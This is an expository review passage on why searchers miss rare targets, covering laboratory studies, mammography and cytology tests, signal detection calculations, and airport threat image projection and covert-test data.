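*Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* investigated how people decide when to give up. While observers searched, the experimenters secretly added a target to the display after a delay. When the delay was two seconds rather than four, observers gave up sooner on displays with no target and looked at fewer objects first. In one experiment, observers in the two-second condition answered "absent" more than three seconds, or 25 per cent, faster than people who did the task without inserted targets. People apparently learn from their successful searches how long to keep looking.

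That experiment changed how quickly people found targets, not how often targets appeared, so it shows that experience can move the quitting threshold but not that rarity moves it in the same way. If the same effect applies to screening, an officer who finds mainly the obvious guns could learn to stop searching before reaching the well-hidden ones.

### Weaker guidance towards rare targets

Colour and other simple features draw searchers' attention to likely objects, a process that psychologists call guidance. Baggage scanners assist it by showing most explosives and other organic material in orange, and metals in blue. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, describe a study by Stroud and colleagues in which people mostly looked at objects in the target's colour if those objects usually turned out to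 be targets. Participants relied on colour much less if many objects in that colour were distractors.

When targets are rare, every cue is unreliable in the sense that following it seldom leads to a target. For example, nearly all the orange and blue objects that an airport officer sees are harmless. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that officers may have to resist the tendency to stop using colour, because they can still use it to decide which parts of the bag to ignore.

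*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) summarises eye-tracking studies in which searchers took longer to first look at a target when it was rare. Weaker guidance of attention towards rare targets would cause such a delay. It would also make early quitting more harmful, because searchers would give up sooner but need more time to reach the target.

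Experimenters can make one kind of target rare while keeping targets in general common. *Relative Prevalence* used this design to control for key-pressing habits. People searched for two kinds of target, and one or the other appeared on half the trials, so they had equal reason to press either key. Becker and colleagues report that people in such experiments still miss more of the rarer kind. Neither a habit of answering "absent" nor a quitting threshold that depends on how often targets appear overall can explain this.

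Becker and colleagues used a task with no separate trials. In their main comparison, 193 people looked for a T or an L among 24 similar shapes. Some saw still displays lasting six seconds each. Others watched shapes drift across the screen without a break for 24 minutes and pressed a key only when they saw a target. This second group had no "absent" key and no separate displays to finish. If early quitting causes most of the low-prevalence effect, the effect should have been much smaller with moving shapes.

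The prevalence effect was about the same size with still and moving displays. Averaged over both, people missed 51.6 per cent of targets when 40 per cent of the six-second periods contained one, and 56.5 per cent when 10 per cent did. The gap was similar in a second experiment, in which 115 people looked for a common letter and a rare one at the same time. They missed 58.6 per cent of the common targets and 63.2 per cent of the rare ones, again with no reliable difference between still and moving displays.

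Becker and colleagues attribute the misses to an activation threshold. On this account, the visual system gives every object in view a level of activation, which is higher if the object stands out or resembles the target. The searcher closely inspects only objects above the threshold. When targets are rare, the threshold rises, and the searcher never inspects a target with only moderate activation. In a still display, the search ends sooner because fewer objects qualify for inspection. Early quitting would be a consequence of the higher threshold rather than a separate cause of misses.

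The evidence for this account is indirect. Becker and colleagues did not track eye movements, and they acknowledge that people watching the moving shapes might have "quit" by looking away from the screen or no longer trying. A stricter criterion for each object would also explain the result. They doubt that this is the full explanation, mainly because people in Peltier and Becker's study had never looked at most of the targets they missed, but that study used still displays. The prevalence effect was also small, at about five percentage points. The experiment shows that people can miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they have no trial to end early, but early quitting may still be important when they do.

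Chan and Chan (2022), in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, had already found an effect of rarity. In one of their experiments, people watched for two kinds of target, one defined by colour and the other by orientation. They missed more of the orientation targets in sessions where colour targets were the more common kind. They hardly ever missed the colour targets, so the relative frequency of those targets made no such difference. This fits the idea of an activation threshold, since a target that stands out strongly would pass even a high threshold.

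### Wandering minds

Searching for something that rarely appears is dull, and Dewis and colleagues tested whether people miss rare targets because their minds wander. Sixty people searched 1,420 displays for a coloured T among Ls, with a target in either 10 or 50 per cent of them. After one in four displays, the computer asked whether they had been thinking about the search or something else.

People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, especially if targets were rare. Dewis and colleagues compared statistical models of the answers on target-present trials using Bayes factors, which compare how well models account for the data. The best model included mind wandering but not prevalence, and the Bayes factors favoured it by about eight to one or more over models that included both. Taken literally, this would mean that prevalence has no effect of its own, a position Dewis and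 colleagues call extreme and do not adopt. A second method of comparison barely distinguished the leading models, and their regression analysis showed a direct effect of prevalence on misses.

Two other results count against mind wandering as the main cause. People took longer to say "absent" when their minds had wandered, so mind wandering cannot explain why people usually say it sooner when targets are rare. If long runs of empty displays make people lose concentration, reports of mind wandering should also have been more common on empty displays in the low-prevalence group, but the researchers found a clear difference only on displays that contained a target.

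People may also have judged their concentration partly by how the search had gone. They received no feedback, but Fleck and Mitroff's observers sometimes knew they had just missed a target, and someone who suspects a mistake may be more inclined to report a lapse of attention. Dewis and colleagues cannot rule this out because they measured mind wandering without manipulating it. They also point out that frequent questions about concentration may have kept people more focused than usual, which would bias the results in the other direction.

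### Is the shift a mistake?

Slips and lapses of attention are mistakes by the searcher's own standards. A stricter criterion may not be a mistake, because the best criterion depends on prevalence, as in the road-hazard example.

Suppose that an observer wants to give as many correct answers as possible. Let x be the suspicion that an item arouses, on the same scale as c. A level of suspicion x is e^(d'x) times as likely to come from an item with a target as from one without. Before the observer looks, the odds that the item contains a target are p/(1 − p), where p is the prevalence. Multiplying the two gives the odds after looking, and the observer should say "present" when these exceed 1. That happens when x is greater than the value that the earlier formula gives when both errors are equally serious:

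c = ln[(1 − p)/p]/d'

With a d' of 2 and a prevalence of 50 per cent, c is 0, and the miss rate and false alarm rate are both 16 per cent. At 2 per cent prevalence, c is 1.95 and the false alarm rate is about 0.2 per cent. The miss rate is 83 per cent, even though the observer sees as well as before and makes the best possible use of the evidence.

When there are 49 harmless items for every target, "absent" is more likely to be correct even for an item that looks as suspicious as the average target. In this model, an item with a target is 7.4 times as likely as a harmless one to look that suspicious, but harmless items are so much more common that the chance of a target is only about 13 per cent.

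Choosing the answer most likely to be correct may still be a bad policy when misses matter much more than false alarms. The table shows what would happen over 100,000 items, 2,000 of which contain targets. The last column counts each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 49.

| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Wrong answers | Cost if a miss counts as 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1.95 | 1,656 | 158 | 1,814 | about 81,000 |
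| c = 0 | 317 | 15,548 | 15,865 | about 31,000 |
| Always say "absent" | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 98,000 |

The observer with the most correct answers is right 98.2 per cent of the time, but someone who always said "absent" without looking would be right 98 per cent of the time. Accuracy is therefore a nearly useless measure of performance when targets are this rare, and rewarding people for it gives them little reason to search.

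If a miss is 49 times as serious as a false alarm, that exactly offsets the odds of 49 to 1 against a target. The best criterion returns to 0 and the miss rate to 16 per cent, but the searcher then makes more than 15,000 false alarms.

Real observers seem to adjust less than the formula recommends. Fleck and Mitroff's observers without the escape key had a d' of about 3.7, for which the best criterion rises from 0 to 1.05 as prevalence falls from 50 to 2 per cent. Their criterion rose by only 0.8, from 0.6 to 1.4. If all errors were equally serious, they were too conservative at both levels. They were even further from the ideal if they took seriously their instructions to treat the tools as dangerous items that they must not miss. Slips probably account for some of this apparent conservatism, because the calculation of c treats every miss as a decision.

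People can take the consequences of their errors into account when those consequences are real to them. Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009), in *Homo economicus in visual search*, varied both how often a target appeared and the rewards and penalties for finding or missing it. Detection fell as the target became rarer, but the researchers concluded that people were maximising their expected reward. Their analysis allowed for people perceiving rewards out of proportion to the actual amounts, which makes it easier for choices to count as optimal. Even so, the experiment suggests that a searcher who misses many rare targets may be responding sensibly to the incentives.

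Quitting early can also be sensible. As Kunar and colleagues point out, it gives the right answer on most trials when targets are rare, and how long a search is worth continuing depends on prevalence, the consequences of a miss, and the value of the searcher's time.

Missing a gun is always an error, but it shows that the searcher's criterion was bad only if the searcher gave misses too little weight. At the rate at which American officers find firearms, a miss would have to be about 135,000 times as serious as a false alarm to justify a criterion of 0. With a d' of 2, officers using that criterion would stop about one harmless bag in six. An airport that won't accept so many searches has to accept a higher miss rate or improve its officers' ability to tell guns from other objects. At 2 per cent prevalence, raising d' from 2 to 4 would cut the miss rate from 83 to 15 per cent for an observer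 whose criterion minimizes total errors, with no increase in false alarms.

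## Tests of radiologists, cytologists and airport screeners

Professionals are usually better than novices at telling targets from harmless objects. In Lyu and colleagues' blood-cell study, professionals classified 79.7 per cent of the cells correctly and novices 67.7 per cent. This skill lowers the miss rate at any prevalence, but the miss rate could still rise as targets become rarer. To test this, researchers have to show professionals the same targets at two prevalence levels. Few have done this, because professionals are busy and a realistic test needs many cases without targets.

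### Planted cases in a breast screening service

In their mammography study, Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by using a hospital's own patients, almost none of whom had cancer, as the cases without targets. Birdwell, the radiologist on the team, chose the 100 mammograms to add. Fifty came from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two more years. The other 50 showed cancer. Some of these showed cancers that screening had found and a biopsy had confirmed. Others were taken a year or two before the diagnosis, and the original reader had passed them as normal, although Birdwell could see the cancer in hindsight.

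The team gave each case a fictitious name and history and added it to the batches of mammograms that 14 radiologists were reading hours or days after the women's visits. Over nine months this raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3 to about 1 per cent. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. They learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file a final abnormal report on it.

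Each case went through the service once, so only one radiologist read it there. Each radiologist read about eight planted cases. That was too few to calculate individual miss rates, so Evans and colleagues treated the whole practice as a single observer. Together, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30 per cent) and raised false alarms on 20 per cent of the normal cases.

Nine months after the last planted case, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. They missed 12 per cent of the cancers and raised false alarms on 27 per cent of the normal cases. The difference from the clinic was statistically reliable for misses but not for false alarms. These figures exclude cases that the same radiologist had already read in the clinic, but including them did not change the pattern.

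In the laboratory, all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one radiologist found each of the other eight. Oddly, six of the seven that everyone found had high difficulty ratings, compared with three of the other eight. The cancers missed in the clinic were therefore not simply the hardest cases, but 15 are too few to show what else they had in common.

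The criterion c, calculated from the overall rates, was about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists required more evidence in the clinic. Sensitivity (d') also seemed to differ, at about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. If every reading is treated as independent, the difference in c is nearly three times its standard error, but the difference in d' is only about 1.5 times its standard error and could be due to chance. A real loss of sensitivity in the clinic would not be surprising, though, because a radiologist who stops looking before reaching a tumour has no evidence of it to weigh.

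Even in the clinic, the radiologists' criterion was far from the one that would be best if only prevalence mattered. For someone who believes that 0.3 per cent of women have cancer and has a d' of 1.4, a criterion of 0.16 is best if a miss is about 270 times as serious as a false alarm. With the same values in the laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, the best policy would have been to flag nearly every image. The radiologists' criterion did shift in the right direction for the higher prevalence, but only by a small part of the distance.

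### Clinic against laboratory

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two readings differed in more than prevalence. They could not raise prevalence in the clinic even to 10 per cent without the radiologists noticing. They argue that lack of motivation is unlikely to explain the extra misses, because radiologists should try harder when they think the patients are real.

This argument covers effort but not consequences. A false alarm in the clinic means more tests and some anxious days for a healthy woman, but in the laboratory it has no consequences, so a radiologist is free to flag anything doubtful. That would produce fewer misses and more false alarms even if prevalence had no effect. However, a laboratory miss has no consequences either, so it is hard to predict whether the lower stakes would lead radiologists to flag more cases or fewer. Reading time may also have played a part. Three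 hours for 100 cases is almost two minutes each, and if the radiologists' workload made them read faster in the clinic, they may have missed more cancers there as a result.

*The "laboratory" effect* (2008) compared radiologists' performance in the clinic and the laboratory. In the laboratory, nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms that they had earlier read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. On average they performed significantly better in the clinic, and they also varied less from one another there. Both sets of laboratory mammograms contained more disease than ordinary screening does, so the radiologists did worse in the setting where cancer was more common.

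That result makes it less likely that the laboratory setting alone helped the radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues. The result does not contradict the low-prevalence effect, because the researchers judged performance by hits and correct rejections together, and extra false alarms can outweigh a fall in misses. Rereading old clinical cases makes clinical performance look better than it was if many of the cancers are known only because a radiologist found them in the clinic. Evans and colleagues avoided that bias by collecting a new clinical reading of every case. Comparisons of clinical and test conditions differ on which gives better results.

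### Cytologists and new airport officers

A test that keeps the setting the same at both prevalence levels avoids these difficulties. Evans led one in 2011 with two groups of cytologists, who examine cervical smears for abnormal cells. They judged photographs of cells, of which either half or only a few (2 or 5 per cent) were abnormal. When abnormal cells were rare, the miss rate rose from 17 to 30 per cent in the Boston group and from 27 to 42 per cent in the South Wales group. The groups saw different images, so their miss rates cannot be compared with each other.

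The cytologists were in an experiment at both prevalence levels, so a difference between real and pretend patients cannot explain the result. The South Wales group also had to mark where the abnormality was, which makes lucky guesses less likely when targets are common. According to Lyu and colleagues, the cytologists showed the effect without feedback, probably because they already knew how rare abnormal cells usually are.

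The miss rate rose 1.8-fold in Boston and 1.6-fold in South Wales, compared with 2.5-fold in the mammography study. These ratios cannot show whether expertise weakens the effect, because the rise among novices varied just as widely between the 2005 and 2007 experiments. The blood-cell study provides better evidence because professionals and novices judged images from the same collection. In that study, the professionals' criterion shifted less than the novices'.

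Wolfe and his colleagues tested newly trained airport officers in 2013, and he reports a similar prevalence effect in them. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the officers searched five sets of X-rayed bags for guns, knives and bombs. The fourth set contained many of these weapons, and the other four contained few. The officers were better at finding them in the fourth set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth.

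This result is harder to interpret because the officers had already searched three sets when they reached the fourth, so practice may have helped them. Practice would also have helped them in the fifth. Laboratory experiments that controlled for practice make prevalence a likely cause, but the officers' results alone cannot separate its effect from that of practice. The results also do not show how officers perform after years at a checkpoint, since these officers had only just finished training.

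### An unchanged ROC curve

Reader studies in radiology had seemed to show that prevalence makes no difference. In a study published in 2003, Gur and his colleagues had 14 readers look for lung nodules, interstitial disease (which affects the tissue around the lung's air sacs) and pneumothorax (air trapped outside the lung). They tested five levels of prevalence and found no detectable difference in the area under the ROC curve.

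A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every criterion a reader might use. To draw one, researchers ask readers to rate how confident they are that each image shows disease. They then calculate both rates as if the readers had called every image above a certain rating abnormal, and repeat this for each rating on the scale. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal image gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one. It is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who always rates abnormal images higher than normal ones.

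The *Receiver operator characteristic analysis primer* explains that the area under the curve does not depend on the reader's threshold for calling an image abnormal. In the bell-curve model, a reader with a d' of 2 misses 16 per cent of targets with a criterion of 0 and 50 per cent with a criterion of 1, but the area is 0.92 in both cases. Researchers who look only at the area could therefore report no effect of prevalence even when the miss rate has roughly tripled.

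In *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007) compared the ratings in the 2003 data. The ratings changed with prevalence by about the same amount for images with and without disease. If every rating moves by the same amount, the images stay in the same order, so prevalence could change the ratings without changing the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that an abnormal image is rated above a normal one.

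Surprisingly, however, readers were on average *more* confident that disease was present when it was rarer. Evans and colleagues correctly cite the reanalysis as consistent with a shift in criterion, but the shift is in the liberal direction. If the readers had called every image above a fixed rating abnormal, they would have missed fewer cases at low prevalence, whereas the radiologists in the clinic missed more.

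One possible reason is that readers rate images relative to the others in the set. In a set with little disease, a moderately suspicious image is among the most suspicious and may get a high rating. This would resemble the finding by Levari and colleagues that people called more dots blue as blue dots became rare. Another possible reason is that a rating has no consequences, unlike a decision to call a woman back. Either explanation would make confidence ratings a poor guide to what radiologists do in the clinic, but Gur and colleagues did not design the original study to test either one.

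### What radiologists expect

Researchers can also change only what radiologists believe about prevalence. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues divided 22 experienced radiologists into three groups with different expectations of prevalence and gave them all the same 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal. Radiologists who expected more disease looked at the images for longer but were no more accurate.

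*An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reports viewing times from two studies of the same design by Reed's team. Radiologists who believed 9 of the 30 X-rays were abnormal spent an average of 8 to 10 seconds on each normal one. Those who believed 22 were abnormal spent 17 to 18 seconds. A normal image contains nothing to find, so the time spent on it shows when the radiologist gave up. Experts, like the students in laboratory experiments, evidently set their quitting threshold partly by how common they expect targets to be.

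The extra time did not measurably improve accuracy, but this is weak evidence that quitting early does little harm. There were only about seven radiologists in each group and 15 abnormal X-rays, so only a large benefit would have shown up. Even the lowest expected prevalence, 30 per cent, was about a hundred times the prevalence of cancer in breast screening.

*Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016) changed expectations more naturally, through the patient's clinical history. In the study, 33 radiologists looked for signs of cancer in 47 chest X-rays. Radiologists with a higher expectation of disease reported more abnormalities that were not there. According to Lyu and colleagues, the share of real abnormalities found did not change significantly. If false alarms rose and hits did not, d' fell, so the expectation of disease did not simply trade misses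 for false alarms. However, a modest increase in hits could have gone undetected.

### When the rare target is the serious one

The strongest evidence that expertise can protect against the effect of low prevalence comes from a Japanese study, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013). Ten radiologists and ten novices looked for three kinds of lesion in lung scans. Bullae, which are air pockets that usually do not matter, appeared in 40 per cent of the images, ground-glass nodules, which can be early cancers, in 8 per cent, and obvious cancers in 2 per cent. The other half showed healthy lungs. Nobody told the participants these proportions.

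| Share of lesions missed | Bulla (40% of images) | Ground-glass nodule (8%) | Cancer (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novices** | 6.7% | 8.7% | 11.5% |
| **Radiologists** | 4.3% | 1.7% | 1.5% |

The novices' miss rate rose as lesions became rarer, but not reliably. The radiologists missed a larger share of the common lesions than of either rare kind, the reverse of the usual effect. Nakashima and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists' knowledge of which lesions are serious. Radiologists often leave a single bulla out of a report even when they have seen it, so they may have seen some of the "missed" bullae and disregarded them out of habit.

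The three lesions also differed in colour, with bullae shown as black circles, ground-glass nodules as grey ones and cancers as white ones. The researchers never changed which kind was rare. Cancers might therefore have been easier to see, but then the novices should have missed fewer of them too, so the radiologists' knowledge is a more likely explanation than colour.

The task was much easier than real screening, however. Each image was a single slice shown for at most a second, and the lesions were plainly larger than the blood vessels around them. The radiologists had a d' of about 4.5 and together missed only about six of the 400 cancers they saw, so there was little room for rarity to increase misses. Half the images contained a lesion of some kind, so the radiologists had no reason to get used to finding nothing. The experiment shows that experts can give priority to a rare, serious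 target among common, trivial ones, but the result may not apply to a radiologist who reads hundreds of normal mammograms in a row.

Practice with the task did not have the same effect as medical knowledge. Over 2,000 images, the novices cut their false alarm rate from 9 to 2 per cent, but their overall miss rate stayed between 5 and 7 per cent.

### How experts and novices become conservative

Professionals and novices may shift their criterion in different ways. Trueblood (2019) reported that in the earlier blood-cell study, where participants knew the prevalence, prevalence changed the criterion but not d' in both groups. She then fitted a drift diffusion model, the kind that Peltier and Becker used to explain looking times. A neural network estimated how much each cell looked like a blast cell, and this estimate set the rate at which evidence accumulated in the model.

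In novices, prevalence mainly changed the starting point, as if they leaned towards the likelier answer before looking at the cell. In experts, it mainly changed the rate of accumulation, as if every cell looked a little more normal when blast cells were rare. In the model, looking longer reduces the influence of the starting point because more evidence outweighs it, but a bias in the rate of accumulation keeps growing. Slowing down would therefore help experts less. This depends on the model being right, since both biases shift the criterion in much the same way.

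In the 2025 blood-cell study, the most recent of these tests of professionals, there was only one sign of a change in sensitivity. Among the nine professionals who started without feedback, d' was higher at 20 per cent prevalence than at 50 per cent, which is the opposite of what we would expect if rarity made people see worse. Lyu and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that 20 per cent was closer to what the professionals were used to. They found no such difference among professionals who started with feedback, so the result may well be due to chance.

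More experience did not clearly reduce the shift in criterion either. With feedback, both the nine professionals who reviewed more than 1,000 blood smears a year and the nine who reviewed fewer than 500 became more conservative as blast cells became rarer. Lyu and colleagues also point out that a professional's role in the hospital affects how rare targets are. In many large hospitals, a machine sorts the blood cells first, a technologist then reviews a set with a higher proportion of abnormal cells, and a pathologist reviews a set with a higher proportion still.

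### Computer marks and the share of misses due to rarity

The extra misses in the mammography study occurred even though the planted mammograms carried marks from computer-aided detection, software that flags suspicious areas. The marks may still have prevented some misses, since the study had no unmarked images for comparison. It is also unknown whether marks from today's AI systems, which are far more capable than the software of 2013, weaken the low-prevalence effect, because none of the experiments on professionals described here varied both prevalence and marking.

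Wolfe suggests that rarity might cause perhaps half the misses in breast screening, because radiologists missed 30 per cent of the planted cancers in the clinic and less than half as many in the laboratory. The clinic figure is at the top of the usual estimates for screening. The suggestion assumes that prevalence caused the whole difference and that the planted cancers were typical, even though Birdwell included some that a radiologist had already missed once. The normal cases may have been unusual too, since radiologists flagged 20 per cent of them in the clinic, compared with 8.3 per cent of all screens in the 2023 American benchmarks. This comparison is rough because the benchmarks cover tomosynthesis and the planted cases were ordinary mammograms.

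The rarity of cancer has not become a standard explanation for missed cancers in radiology. In *Why we still miss breast cancers*, Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that radiologists misdiagnose 10 to 30 per cent of breast cancers on screening mammograms. Their table of causes includes distraction, dense breast tissue, poor positioning and stopping after the first finding, but not the rarity of cancer. They also advise radiologists to focus on prevalence to counter the influence of recent cases. This is sensible for avoiding false alarms, but it could lead to more misses if a radiologist took it as a reason to doubt a faint sign of cancer.

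### Planted cases and prepared sets

Planting cases in live work lets researchers observe radiologists under their usual workload and interruptions, when they believe that a patient's health depends on their answer. It also measures misses directly, because the researchers know the correct answer before anyone reads the image. The usual method is to review the earlier mammograms of women later found to have cancer. According to Evans and colleagues, this gives miss rates from 10 to 35 per cent, and the result depends on whether the reviewer knows about the later diagnosis. They therefore propose planting cases as a routine quality check.

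The method produces data slowly. Fifty planted cancers raised prevalence by about 0.7 percentage points, which implies that the 14 radiologists read some 7,000 mammograms in the nine months, or about 500 each. To measure one radiologist's miss rate to within ten percentage points, a hospital would need to plant about 80 cancers in that person's work, which would take more than 15 years at the same rate. A hospital could plant cancers faster, but that would raise the prevalence it wanted to study.

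A prepared set of images yields readings much faster. Six radiologists produced 600 readings in three hours each, whereas the clinic produced 100 in nine months. Because every reader sees every image, researchers can distinguish misses caused by difficult images from those caused by careless readers, track eye movements, and calculate d' and c for each person. They can also change only the expected prevalence, as Reed's team did. But the radiologists know they are taking a test and no patient is waiting for the result.

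Evans and colleagues suggest comparing readings at lower and higher prevalence, both in the clinic. Researchers would plant some cases in ordinary screening and others at the next stage, where radiologists examine women whom screening has already flagged and cancer is much more common. The two stages would differ in more than prevalence, since radiologists at the second stage already have a reason to suspect cancer.

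## Airport checkpoint records and a baggage-screening game

Airports plant targets in live work on a much larger scale than Evans and colleagues did in their breast screening service. They use threat image projection (TIP), which adds stored X-ray images of weapons and bombs to those of passengers' bags. Airports know which images contain a projected threat, so they can count how many their officers miss. Many countries require airports to use TIP, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022).

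### How threat image projection works

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how threat image projection (TIP) worked at a European airport. While an officer inspects bags, the software occasionally picks a stored image of a threat at random and places it at a random position in the image of a real bag. Airports generally add threats to between 1 and 4 per cent of bag images, and this airport added them to 2.9 per cent. Each of its two types of X-ray machine had a library of about 1,000 threat images, more than half of them showing bombs, with four views of each object.

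An officer who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the system projected it. If it did, the officer inspects the bag again without the projected threat, because the bag could still contain a real one. If it did not, officers search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. When an officer does not respond to a projected threat in time, a message reports the miss (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*).

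The system logs every projected threat as a hit or a miss, and airports often calculate each officer's hit rate every six months. The European Union requires extra training for officers who score below a threshold. Some airports also reward or penalise officers according to their scores.

TIP therefore changes both the prevalence officers experience and the feedback they get. At 2.9 per cent, officers see a threat in about one bag in 34, roughly 4,000 times as often as American officers find a gun. They also learn when they have missed a projected threat. A TIP hit rate measures how well officers search under these conditions. They might miss a larger share of threats if they saw only real ones.

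In cabin baggage screening, TIP does not provide a proper false alarm rate because it records an alarm whenever an officer presses the button with no projected threat present, even if the officer has correctly spotted a real knife or a forbidden bottle of water. In checked baggage screening, where many officers work out of sight of passengers, the system can show stored images of whole bags, including harmless ones, and count the false alarms on those.

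Without a false alarm rate, researchers cannot calculate d' or c, so they cannot tell whether an officer with a high score is good at recognising weapons or just stops a lot of bags. The rate of alarms without a projected threat ranged from 0 to 19 per cent among the 333 cabin-baggage officers whom Hofer and Schwaninger studied.

### How many projected threats a score needs

A few easy or difficult images can raise or lower an officer's score by chance. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between officers. At a reliability of 0.7, the remaining 30 per cent of the variation is measurement error.

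Buser and colleagues estimated reliability from 1,199,838 TIP events (projected threats) that 728 officers saw between July 2015 and June 2019. They randomly split each officer's events into two halves, calculated a hit rate for each half, and measured how closely the two hit rates agreed across officers. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results. They also confirmed that a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, accurately describes how reliability rises with the number of events:

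r₂ = k r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) r₁]

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original score and r₂ is the reliability of a score based on k times as many events. In the first half-year, 93 events gave a reliability of 0.7. A reliability of 0.9 requires a k of about 3.9, or roughly 360 events.

| TIP events needed per officer | Reliability 0.7 | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 93 | 159 | 357 |
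| Eighth half-year | 189 | 324 | 728 |
| Average of all eight | 125 | 214 | 481 |

About 100 events were enough for a reliability of 0.7 in the first five half-years, when the average hit rate was below 90 per cent. An officer has to inspect about 3,450 bags to see 100 projected threats at 2.9 per cent prevalence. The same officer would have to screen about 13.5 million travellers to encounter 100 guns at the rate American officers find them.

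More events were needed because the average hit rate rose and the officers' scores became too similar to tell apart. Hofer and Schwaninger had seen the same problem in cabin baggage in 2005, when hit rates were very high and the correlation between scores on odd and even days was only 0.33, even with seven months of data. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether their officers had become better at finding threats or had learned the images in the library. An officer who saw the average of 345 events every half-year would have seen about 2,760 in four years, enough to see most of the stored weapons several times. The airport replaced at least 10 per cent of the images each year.

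Officers may have to retrain because of a low score, so the scores need to be reliable. Buser and colleagues cite a recommended minimum reliability of 0.8 for scores that have consequences for an individual. In the last half-year, 82 per cent of officers had seen too few projected threats for their scores to reach that minimum. An officer with a true hit rate of 85 per cent could easily score anywhere between 78 and 92 per cent on 100 events, so an airport with a retraining threshold of 80 per cent would retrain some competent officers and overlook some weak ones.

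### TIP scores and covert tests

A reliable score can still be invalid, meaning that it doesn't reflect the ability it is supposed to measure. If officers learned to spot the artificial look of projected images, their scores would be consistent but would be a poor measure of their ability to find a real gun. Buser and colleagues checked validity using covert tests, in which the airport sent people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items. They analysed only tests with the item in a bag, and compared each result with the officer's average TIP score from the half-year before and after the test.

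Officers found the item in 79 per cent of the tests, and those with higher TIP scores found it more often. The odds of finding it were 1.46 times as high when the TIP score was one standard deviation higher (95 per cent confidence interval about 1.25 to 1.72). The paper's text gives 1.48, but the figure calculated from the model's coefficient is 1.46. For an officer with a 79 per cent chance of finding the item, a TIP score one standard deviation higher would correspond to a chance of about 85 per cent. This difference is useful, but far too small for a TIP score to predict the result of any one test.

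The paper gives inconsistent numbers of covert tests and officers. The sample description lists 1,194 tests of 474 officers, the analysis uses 1,184 tests of 468 officers, and the abstract gives 1,184 tests of 474 officers. The result is probably based on 1,184 tests of 468 officers, because those figures match the average of 2.53 tests per officer. The separate counts for guns, bombs, knives and other items add up to 1,483, so at least one of those counts must be wrong. These discrepancies don't change the direction of the association.

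Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe had earlier found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP scores and covert-test results in one data set and no correlation in another. The larger study by Buser and colleagues is better evidence that the scores are valid, though it covers only one airport.

Differences in criterion could also explain part of the association. Officers who stop many bags will find more projected threats and more of the testers' weapons, even if they are no better than their colleagues at telling weapons from harmless objects. This may not matter to an airport that only wants to know who is likely to stop a gun, but it matters when the airport chooses a remedy.

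Officers had a higher hit rate for projected threats than for covert tests, so a TIP score of 90 per cent does not mean an officer would find 90 per cent of real weapons. Buser and colleagues attribute the gap to easy and unrealistic TIP images. The gap is not evidence of a low-prevalence effect, because the two kinds of threat differed in difficulty as well as frequency.

### The American covert tests of 2015

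Officers in the United States did much worse, failing 95 per cent of a series of undercover tests, according to the aviation site 50skyshades. The disclosure of serious screening failures led to the removal of the TSA's acting head in June 2015, according to The Washington Times (2015). The test results are often cited as proof that officers miss weapons because weapons are rare.

Later that year, John Roth, the Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security, testified to Congress about tests at eight airports. Roth (2015) said his team had tested the checkpoint as a whole. He attributed the failures to technology, TSA procedures and human error, and said that layers of security were "simply missing". Roth (2016) said the summer 2015 tests were meant to evaluate officers and Automated Target Recognition, the software that looks for hidden objects in body-scanner images. He could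 discuss the results only in general terms because the audits contained classified or sensitive information.

The public accounts therefore do not show how many failures involved an officer looking at an X-ray image of a bag. If a scanner fails to flag an object under someone's clothes, or an officer does not follow the search procedure, the tester gets through no matter how common weapons are. The testers also did not compare the result with one from a checkpoint where threats were common. The failures could have happened with or without a low-prevalence effect.

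Real weapons and bombs are extremely rare at European checkpoints too, yet officers there missed the item in only 21 per cent of covert tests. Rarity alone can hardly explain why the failure rate in another series of tests was 95 per cent. The technology, the procedures and the difficulty of the tests could all have contributed to the difference. American investigators tested another 20 airports in 2017 and again found human, technical and procedural failures, according to *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019).

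### Time at the screen

Neither TIP records nor covert tests count misses of real threats. Each airport also tends to keep the share of bags with projected threats fairly constant, so its records are of little use for comparing prevalence levels. Comparisons between airports would be hard to interpret because airports also differ in their image libraries, machines and training. Researchers have used the records mainly to study how performance changes during a session at the screen.

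European rules limit continuous X-ray inspection to 20 minutes. Citing an airport security expert, Buser (2023) says in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that the limit is probably based on vigilance research. The rule may therefore come from studies of a task other than X-ray inspection, as in the United States.

Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed four months of TIP data from an Australian airport where sessions lasted up to 30 minutes. The hit rate fell over time only when officers inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, and the decline then started after about ten minutes.

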